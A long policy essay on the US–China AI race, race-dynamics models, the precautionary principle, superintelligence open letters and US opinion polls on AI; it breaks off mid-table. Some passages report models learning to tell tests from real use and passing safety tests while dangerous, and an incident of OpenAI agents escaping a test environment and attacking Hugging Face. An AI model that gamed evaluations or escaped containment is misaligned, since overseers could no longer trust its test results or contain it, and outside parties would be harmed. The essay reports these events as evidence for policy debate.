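US officials argue that if the United States restrains its AI developers and China does not, the world will still get powerful AI, but China will lead and set the standards. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who said when announcing a Senate hearing in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, writing in a post quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard".

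Dario Amodei, chief executive of the frontier developer Anthropic, accepts part of this argument even though he wants AI development to slow down. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his September 2026 essay. Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. He expects Chinese projects to take risks with alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) that American companies are trying to avoid. He fears that even if those projects stayed in control of their systems, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

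A lead could also give a country time to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country well ahead could use some of its lead to pause and work on alignment, while a country in a close race would risk falling behind if it did. This argument for racing accepts that the technology is dangerous.

### What the argument changed in Washington

President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 proved Trump right to revoke the order, because it had hampered American companies "without asking whether China would do the same".

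The administration's AI Action Plan followed in July and opened by declaring that the United States was in a "race to achieve global dominance in AI". According to Transformer, the plan called for removing regulatory barriers, building AI infrastructure faster and discouraging states from regulating AI.

State laws mattered because Congress had passed no general AI law. Companies had already cited competition with China to oppose one state bill, California's SB 1047, which would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz carried the warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, but he mainly objected that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how risky their use was, so the China argument may not have been decisive.

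The push then moved to Washington, where the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strip a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, Trump instead used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The privacy group EPIC has fought these moves and contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026).

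Congress has a clearer power to override the states. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* on a bipartisan House proposal of June 2026 to do so for three years. The proposal would override state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). In December, Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate were still arguing over the idea.

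Supporters of an override also argue that companies would find it expensive to follow fifty different sets of rules. This argument doesn't depend on China, but it only supports having one national rule, whether strict or light. The case for a light rule depends on the fear of losing to China.

That fear has not ruled out all federal oversight. Also in June 2026, Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026). The fear does not always lead to the same policy, either. The Biden administration cited the race when it restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and Anthropic wanted those controls tightened. The chipmaker Nvidia called them "misguided" and said America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

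### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competitors give up when each wants to finish first. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

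A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. The *e* stands for enmity, so a team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when *μ* is large, but a team can win by cutting corners when *μ* is small.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would gain by deviating alone. They first consider the case where nobody knows any team's skill, including their own. All teams choose the same safety level, *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing to a successful rival is worth *s* × *e*. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, the cut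 makes a disaster more likely by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), which is the equilibrium unless it exceeds 1, in which case teams choose full safety. Safety falls as *n* rises because a team that will probably lose has less reason to make its own AI safe.

If everyone knows everyone's skill, the teams' safety choices depend on the skill gap *Δ* between the best team and the second best. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just under *s* − *Δ*. It will do so only if *s* − *Δ* is more than *s*(1 − *e*), the value to it of letting the leader win. The leader can therefore raise its safety to *Δ*/*e*, but no higher, without being overtaken. With *e* = 1 and a gap of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%.

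The formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 1.5:

| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, *e* = 1** | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| **Two teams, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| **Five teams, *e* = 1** | 70% | 75% | 75% |

More teams and greater enmity both raise the danger here, and so, less obviously, does more information. Teams that know nothing about their own or others' skill all take the same moderate precautions. A team that knows it is weak takes bigger risks to compensate, and two teams that know they are close in skill take almost no precautions. But when enmity is low, knowing everyone's skill can be slightly safer than knowing only one's own, as in the second row. And if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, adding teams can reduce the danger, because a weak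 and reckless team is less likely to win.

### What the model leaves out

In this model, the team with the highest score always wins, although real research involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds a setting for how decisive a small lead is. At a setting of 1, a state half a point ahead wins about 62% of the time, and at 10 it wins more than 99% of the time. The paper finds that public information about capabilities makes the race less risky than private information unless small leads are highly decisive. States that discover they are far apart compete less, and this usually outweighs the recklessness of states that discover they are close. The warning that public information adds risk therefore applies mainly to races that a narrow lead can settle.

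Each team also makes only one choice, whereas real developers can watch each other for years and respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that keep advancing until they decide to stop for good. Suppose the risk of disaster eventually outweighs the profit from continuing. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, and both know the other is rational, they stop at or before a definite point. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. A second paper by Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lets companies pause and restart while safety research advances. Even companies that care only about profit can then advance in step with safety research when the danger is high enough, but they race when it is low. Hiding new capabilities makes restraint harder, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead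 before its rival reacts.

These results don't contradict Armstrong and colleagues as much as they seem to. A team can become reckless when it learns that a rival is almost as skilled, but it can stop if it learns that the rival has stopped. Developers in an agreement would need to know whether their rivals have stopped far more than how skilled they are.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the original model also treats every disaster as equally bad for everyone. Many accidents would mostly hurt the company responsible, which gives it a reason to be careful, but the model omits this incentive. It also has no regulator and no safety research that rivals could share.

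### Whether talk of a race creates one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that an AI race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and raise the risk of conflict, and that talking about AI as a race is itself risky. They granted that this language partly reflected real events, such as China's announcement of ambitious national goals, but wanted descriptions of AI that would encourage cooperation. In the race model, hostile language could raise *e*. It could also convince each side that the other will never slow down.

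Supporters of racing can reply that China would compete whatever Americans said. *counter considerations on ai arms races*, an online essay, observes that supporters usually assume this. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, disputes it, arguing that American racing makes Chinese racing more likely. That would mean the United States is not facing a fixed opponent in a prisoner's dilemma.

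Some anecdotal evidence supports this. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a meeting in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out. By her account, a Chinese participant said that its opening line made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. One remark can't show how Beijing makes decisions, but it illustrates how the effect could work.

Transformer also argues that American companies have exaggerated Chinese ambitions for their own benefit. In 2017 Sam Altman reportedly warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public funding to compete. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch. More recently, China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, did not mention AGI and concentrated on spreading AI through industry. The government had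 made no concerted effort to centralise computing power. Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), concludes that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

This evidence is a better guide to what the Chinese state had prioritised than to what Chinese companies will do. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. A government can also change its priorities quickly if it comes to believe a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage.

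### What winning would mean

People who agree that America must win the AI race often disagree about what winning means. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* contrasts military victory, which favours keeping the best systems away from others, with economic victory, which is more like securing oil supplies. David Sacks has defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". If he is right, sales and adoption matter more than having the best model for a few months.

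Bauschard accepts that the United States needs AI for defence and for its economy, but asks how a small advantage on model tests becomes military domination when someone still has to build the drones, find the minerals and train the soldiers. An advantage matters when it lets one side do something the other can't counter, such as disabling the other side's infrastructure. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) distinguishes keeping a general technological lead over China from racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and a government could pursue the first without the second.

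A race to superintelligence could also have no winner. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that the United States could lose such a race, provoke a war, or lose control of the system it builds. They think Aschenbrenner's plan requires China not to attack before America reaches superintelligence, and then to accept American terms or be defeated with acceptable losses. It also requires a US government that would use its lead to improve safety, and they see little sign of one.

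The race model partly supports Aschenbrenner, since in it a leader with a bigger gap can take more safety precautions. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite another model in which a bigger gap reduces risk only when hostility is low and increases it when hostility is high. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes both Sarah Kreps's argument that faster development could help stability and Miles Brundage's warning about unbridled competition. The disagreement is partly about whether the uncertain years before AGI are more dangerous than the rush to reach it.

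### How far behind China is

In June 2026 David Sacks, who had left the White House, estimated that the US led China in AI by six to nine months and warned that overregulation could lose that lead (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). This is a political estimate by an opponent of heavy regulation, and a single number can't show how the lead differs between areas such as cyberattack and robotics. The gap in resources looks larger. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion by Transformer's count, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But Chinese developers have concentrated on efficiency, so spending may overstate the gap in model capabilities.

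Even if Sacks is right, his figure doesn't show that every safety rule would cause too much delay. If the 30-day assessment in Trump's June order delayed American developers by a full 30 days, they would lose between a ninth and a sixth of that lead. They would lose less if they kept training their next model during the assessment, and more if several such delays added up. Amodei treats the lead as time that American companies could use for safety, though they could use it only once. A slowdown longer than the lead would require China to slow down too.

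## The case for acting before the danger is proven

People who want precautions against AI's worst harms to begin now don't have to believe that a disaster is likely. They usually argue along these lines:

1. Some of the harms AI could do, such as a permanent loss of control, cannot be undone.
2. AI capabilities may grow faster than institutions can react.
3. Proof of the danger may come only with the harm itself.
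4. Therefore, precautions have to start on incomplete evidence.

The case for acting early also depends on having a precaution that would reduce the risk by enough to justify its cost. Suppose a disaster would cost 1,000 and has a 5% chance of happening, and a precaution costing 8 would lower that chance to 4%. The precaution is worth taking because it saves 10 on average. But if rival developers ignore it and the chance falls only to 4.9%, it saves 1 on average and isn't worth taking.

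Few critics deny that some harms are permanent. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, doubt that it will advance faster than institutions can adapt or that its dangers will stay hidden until it is too late. Supporters of racing China to develop AI can accept all three premises and still object that American restraint would give China the lead without making anyone safer. Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, thinks institutions will react as AI becomes visibly powerful. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts that governments must sometimes act on incomplete evidence, but objects to principles that demand precautions against every possible harm.

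Some evidence suggests that AI can outpace lawmakers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. If the length of those tasks tripled every year, it would grow 27-fold in three years, which is less time than the EU's AI Act took to go from a proposal to a law in force. However, Bengio and colleagues thought progress might also slow before 2030, and an agent that can do longer tasks isn't necessarily more dangerous.

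### The evidence dilemma

Governments at the Bletchley Park summit asked for the International AI Safety Report, and more than 100 experts contributed to its second edition under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" that arises because AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect. A government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

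The experts don't recommend a policy. The dilemma favours early action only if acting too late is worse than acting too early. Supporters of early action think it is, because repealing a bad law is easier than undoing a catastrophe.

Some risks present a much harder dilemma than others. Bengio and colleagues found robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media, but for risks that depend on future capabilities, they had to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They judged that current systems could not cause a loss of control, meaning AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Experts in the first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), disagreed about whether the most severe risks were decades or only a few years away.

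Testing could settle some of this, but Bengio and colleagues reported that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that safe models pass a test 95% of the time. If dangerous models pass only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger to about 2%. If dangerous models recognise the test and pass 80% of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 9%. A government could then wait for years, see every model pass and still learn very little about whether any of them was dangerous.

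Tests can still reveal a danger before it becomes a catastrophe. Five months after the second edition came out, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The incident didn't meet Bengio and colleagues' definition of a loss of control, but it gave governments evidence they didn't have in February.

In July 2026, a United Nations scientific panel similarly warned that governments may not get clear evidence until it is too late to act on it, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio co-chairs the panel, so its view isn't fully independent of his. He went further in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (2026), citing the summer's incidents and urging the Council to act now.

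### Weak and strong precaution

Environmental policymakers have faced the same dilemma for decades, and many appeal to the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed to a weak version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This removes uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing, but still lets a government reject a measure that costs too much.

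A strong version of the precautionary principle requires regulation whenever an activity might cause serious harm, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. It often requires the people proposing the activity to prove that it is safe. A group of scientists and campaigners placed the burden of proof on those people in the 1998 Wingspread Statement.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle but argues that the strong version forbids every option, including doing nothing. A government that bans genetically modified crops to protect the environment may leave people hungrier. If it keeps a drug off the market until the maker proves it safe, some patients may die waiting. Sunstein thinks the strong version seems to offer guidance only because people notice some risks, especially those of new technologies, and overlook others.

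Applied to AI, a strong precautionary principle would forbid building superintelligence because it might escape human control. It would also forbid not building it because, without it, people might fail to stop a pandemic that it could have prevented. Treating human extinction as an infinite loss doesn't resolve this contradiction. Any chance of preventing extinction would then justify any finite loss, and supporters of either policy could make this argument.

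Sunstein thinks it can be reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad when a catastrophe is possible and nobody can estimate its probability, as long as the precaution doesn't itself impose extreme losses. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), adds the condition that people care relatively little about what they could gain by taking the risk.

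That condition is hard to satisfy for AI, because many people hope it will cure diseases and make them richer. Opponents of superintelligence often reply that narrower AI tools could provide these benefits. If they are right, a ban on superintelligence would give up little, and Sunstein's objection would be much weaker. But nobody knows which cures, if any, would require a superintelligence.

### Waiting for an alarm

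Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and early advocate of AI safety research, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that the danger will never become obvious. If he is right, a government cannot avoid this debate by waiting for obvious danger before it acts. His essay begins with an experiment in which students in a room filling with smoke often did nothing if the people around them stayed calm.

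Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, since most alarms are false. Yet people who hesitate over smoke will leave when an alarm rings. Yudkowsky attributes this to common knowledge. When an alarm rings, everyone knows there may be a fire and knows that everyone else knows, so nobody looks foolish by walking out.

He argued that AGI would give no such signal, because people could dispute every sign that it was near. When a computer beats the world champion at chess, they can conclude that AI has made a great advance or that chess was easier than it looked. Experts can misjudge their own work too. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they achieved it two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

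Yudkowsky picked cases in which the technology soon arrived, and he admits that earlier inventors who thought flight was decades away were right. He argues that not knowing how to build something feels much the same whether success is two years away or fifty. At one conference, most members of a panel of prominent researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers.

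He also proposed a test for people who say they are too uncertain to act. The test is to imagine that everyone on Earth gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by a certain year and agrees on the right response. If acting then feels much easier, something other than uncertainty about the date was holding them back.

One objection is that people can create an alarm. A commenter on the essay pointed out that we respond to fire alarms partly because of drills in childhood, so society could choose a somewhat arbitrary AI milestone and practise responding to it. Companies have tried something similar with "if-then" commitments, promises to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. But most such commitments are voluntary, and a company usually decides for itself whether its model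 has reached the level it set.

Yudkowsky's prediction that the signs would stay disputed has proved more accurate than his view that people fail to act because they fear looking foolish. He wrote that some leading scientists would believe AGI was near when an AI seemed smart in conversation. Chatbots have since become good at conversation, and experts still disagree about how near AGI is. But by September 2026, presidents and prime ministers were publicly calling for AI to remain under human control, so that fear probably isn't the main reason binding rules are still scarce.

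### Three public statements

An open letter can partly serve as an alarm by showing worried people how many others share their worry. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published a letter that called on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly. Bengio and Elon Musk signed it. Silicon Valley did not heed the call, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025), and Musk launched his own AI company later in 2023.

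In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center didn't ask for any particular policy, which may be why the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement along with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI. After that it was harder to dismiss the risk as a fringe concern, but the companies had promised nothing and continued to build more powerful models.

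On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a stronger demand in its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until the public strongly supported building it and there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Its stated aim was to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures opposed a rush to superintelligence. Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm worked the same way, by creating common knowledge.

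More than 700 people had signed the open letter at its launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). They included Hinton, Prince Harry, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser, Susan Rice. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. By mid-2026 there were 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

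The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, as saying it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. But the statement puts the burden of proof on developers, as a strong precautionary principle would. Because it also requires public support, the prohibition would stand if the public objected, even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe.

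Anyone turning the statement into law would have to decide what it prohibits. The institute's introduction to the statement describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. Hardin defines it as AI that can outperform them at "most" such tasks, a threshold developers would reach sooner.

The press release also reported a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% opposed a race to superintelligence. The poll found that 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development, and he seems to have assumed that everyone else opposed a race, but some may have been undecided or wanted only modest rules.

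The statement influenced other campaigns. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders endorsed, repeated its demand with one small change. The declaration asks for consensus that superintelligence "can" be developed safely, rather than that it "will" be. Scientists might agree that a safe method exists and still doubt that every company would use it.

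Governments have moved more cautiously. In September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission wanted mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. Their position is closer to the weak version of the precautionary principle, since mandatory testing doesn't require developers to stop building.

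The Future of Life Institute called for stronger measures. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) demanded licences that would require companies to guarantee a system was safe and controllable before developing it, and again before releasing it. He also wanted a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) welcomed the leaders' proposal for an international institution as a first step, but warned governments not to shield companies from liability in return.

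### Barnett's reply to the pessimists

In late 2023 Barnett argued that many people worried about AI wrongly assumed the rest of humanity would not pay attention. That might have made sense if a small team was going to build a powerful AI in secret, but he expected capabilities to grow visibly over years, giving people time to study failures and tighten the rules. President Biden had just signed an executive order on AI safety and Britain was hosting its first summit, even though AI had so far done little harm.

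Barnett was more worried about bad rules than about having none. He cited as a warning the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which made it illegal to break digital copy protection even when the copying was lawful. Some critics think this discouraged research on cryptography. Barnett therefore wanted safety advocates to help write careful regulations instead of campaigning for regulation in general.

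Several events since then support him. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that in 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit an early version of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" while officials assessed it. The government had already asked Anthropic to restrict two models because of their hacking abilities. The same administration had begun by revoking Biden's order, so it was probably responding to what AI could now do. According to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026), governments and AI companies promised in November to check the most powerful models for dangerous abilities and to alert one another when something goes seriously wrong.

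Other events count against Barnett. Biden's order, which he had treated as a clear sign, lasted less than fifteen months. According to Aguirre, in September 2026 Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #79* that the White House has also decided not to publish its framework for evaluating frontier models.

Another weakness of Barnett's evidence from 2023 is that it included the pause letter and the extinction statement, which campaigners had organised. He thought impressive new language models had done more than the campaigners to prompt the response. But if the campaigners' warnings helped get society to pay attention, the pessimists could have been wrong about what would happen and still have been right to campaign.

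He also gave a 60 to 90% probability that the United States would adopt AI safety rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. A law passed in 2034 would fulfill that forecast, but people who favor acting early fear that it could come too late.

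## How worried the public is about AI

Barnett expected people to pay more attention as AI became visibly more powerful. Americans have grown more worried since 2021, but most of the increase came in a single jump. The best record of it comes from the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation that has asked its probability panel much the same question every year. People say whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give these percentages for "more concerned than excited":

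| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2021** | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| **2022** | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| **2023** | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| **2024** | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| **2025** | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| **2026** | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

The latest figures come from a Pew survey of 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June 2026. The 2021 version of the question began by explaining what AI programs do, but later versions didn't (Pew Research Center, 2026). The change probably made little difference, since the total rose by only one point the next year. The jump came between two polls with the same wording, one in December 2022, two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, and the other in August 2023. A yearly poll can't separate the effect of ChatGPT, the obvious explanation, from the effects of the pause letter and the extinction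 statement, which appeared in the same months.

Overall concern has barely changed since then because two large shifts roughly cancelled out. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. Young adults used to be the least worried group, but a majority of them are now more concerned than excited.

Worry about jobs may be part of the reason. McClain and Park report that 73% of adults under 30 expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. Young adults are also losing trust in companies that use AI. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier, and the drop was especially clear among those under 30.

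Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI from 2021 until June 2025, when the parties were about level at 50% and 51% respectively, according to Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). The national share had hardly changed in the previous year, so Republican concern probably fell while Democratic concern rose.

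Labow reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC by September 2026 that AI was developing too fast. The polling firm YouGov had asked a similar question around the start of June and found a gap of only five points between the parties. President Trump publicly dismissed warnings about AI between the two polls, and some of his supporters may have followed his lead. But the polls used different methods, which could account for some of the change.

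Republicans and Democrats differ more in how strongly they worry about AI than in whether they worry at all. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 adults how concerned they were about AI. Among Democrats, 49% were "very concerned", compared with 28% of Republicans. Including those who were "somewhat concerned", the figures were 89% and 78%. Among women, 44% were very concerned, compared with 32% of men. Only 16% of people in households earning over $200,000 were very excited about AI, but that was about four times the share in households earning under $50,000.

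### How the question changes the answer

In a poll on 9–11 May 2026, 71% of Americans said AI was moving too fast (YouGov, 2026). About three weeks later, 65% said so in another YouGov poll. The drop may not mean that worry eased, because the answers to the first poll add up to 100%, which suggests that YouGov didn't let people say they were unsure. In the second poll, 12% gave none of the three main answers.

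The table compares those results with results from AP-NORC, a Pew survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026) and a Fox News poll of voters (cited in RealClearPolling, *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The last column excludes people who gave no opinion.

| Poll in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Unsure or no answer | Too fast, among those with an opinion |
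|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fox News, January** | 59% | 33% | 6% | 2% | 60% |
| **Pew, 17–23 February** | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| **YouGov, 9–11 May** | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% | 71% |
| **YouGov, 29 May–1 June** | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
| **AP-NORC, 24–28 September** | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 65% |

Among people with an opinion, the share who told YouGov that AI was moving too fast was slightly higher in the second poll than in the first. If nobody changed their mind in the three weeks between the polls, about half of the unsure would have said "too fast" when pressed, and most of the others "about right". The table also shows why it is risky to compare results from different pollsters. Pew let respondents say they were not sure, and one in six did, so the similarity between Pew's 63% in February and AP-NORC's 64% in September is not good evidence that opinion stood still.

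Poll results also depend on whether people are asked to weigh concern against excitement or asked about each separately. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 80% of Americans were concerned about AI, while Pew classes only about half as more concerned than excited. But another 37% told Pew they were equally concerned and excited. Including them brings Pew's figure for concern to 89%, so the two polls' results are consistent on how common worry is. Quinnipiac also found that 35% were excited, many of whom must have been concerned too.

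Small differences in the harm a question describes can matter as much. In March, 30% of employed people told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete. At about the same time, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found that 41% of workers were worried about losing their job or having their hours reduced because of AI. The second question covers more harms, since an employer can cut someone's hours without her job becoming obsolete. Quinnipiac also had live interviewers call people by telephone, while Annenberg surveyed most people online, and some people may not like to tell a stranger that they fear for their job.

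### Jobs, privacy and misuse

Most Americans expect AI to cost jobs, and the share who do is growing. In Pew's June survey, 71% thought it would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and only 5% expected more. Quinnipiac found a faster rise, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. But 69% of employed people in Quinnipiac's poll were not concerned about their own jobs becoming obsolete. Some of them may be too optimistic, but both beliefs can be right. If AI eliminated a tenth of all jobs, nine in ten workers could correctly expect to keep theirs.

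Worry about privacy is about as widespread. Gottfried and colleagues report that 71% of the 5,119 adults in Pew's February survey thought AI would make their personal information less secure, while 3% thought it would be more secure. When YouGov asked about technology in general, 84% of Americans were concerned about its effects on misinformation and 83% about its effects on privacy. Only 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race.

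These figures don't reliably rank people's concerns, because someone can be concerned about every item on a list. Asking people to choose between concerns is a better test. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked respondents which worried them more, people using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing so on their own. 52% chose misuse by people, and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

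The answers a poll offers also affect this kind of result. In another poll cited by RealClearPolling, 29% of respondents named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern as AI improves, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job losses. Electricity rarely comes up in debates about AI risk, but data centres have made it a local issue. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 72% of those who opposed a data centre in their community gave electricity costs as one reason.

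Americans are more hopeful about some uses of AI than about its overall effect. In Annenberg's survey of 1,330 adults, 42% thought AI's effect on the country over the next ten years would be negative and 17% thought it would be positive, but 57% expected it to help medical research. Quinnipiac asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, 3% would rely on the tool alone, while 81% wanted both the tool and a human. Better accuracy might therefore do little to reassure people who object to AI making decisions without a human.

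### Loss of control and extinction

Worry about losing control of AI became much more prominent in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and leaders of several AI companies called for a slowdown. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried AI models would act on their own to harm people. Quinnipiac found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Extinction is the most extreme outcome of losing control, although people could also cause it by misusing AI.

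Polls differ widely on how many people fear extinction from AI. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) describes a September poll by Public First for Politico, in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, including 17% who thought it "almost certain". In a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June, only 27% thought extinction from AI was likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The table adds three YouGov polls, one of them from a report by MarketingProfs.

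| Date | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **April 2023** | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% |
| **Nov.–Dec. 2024** | The same | 36% |
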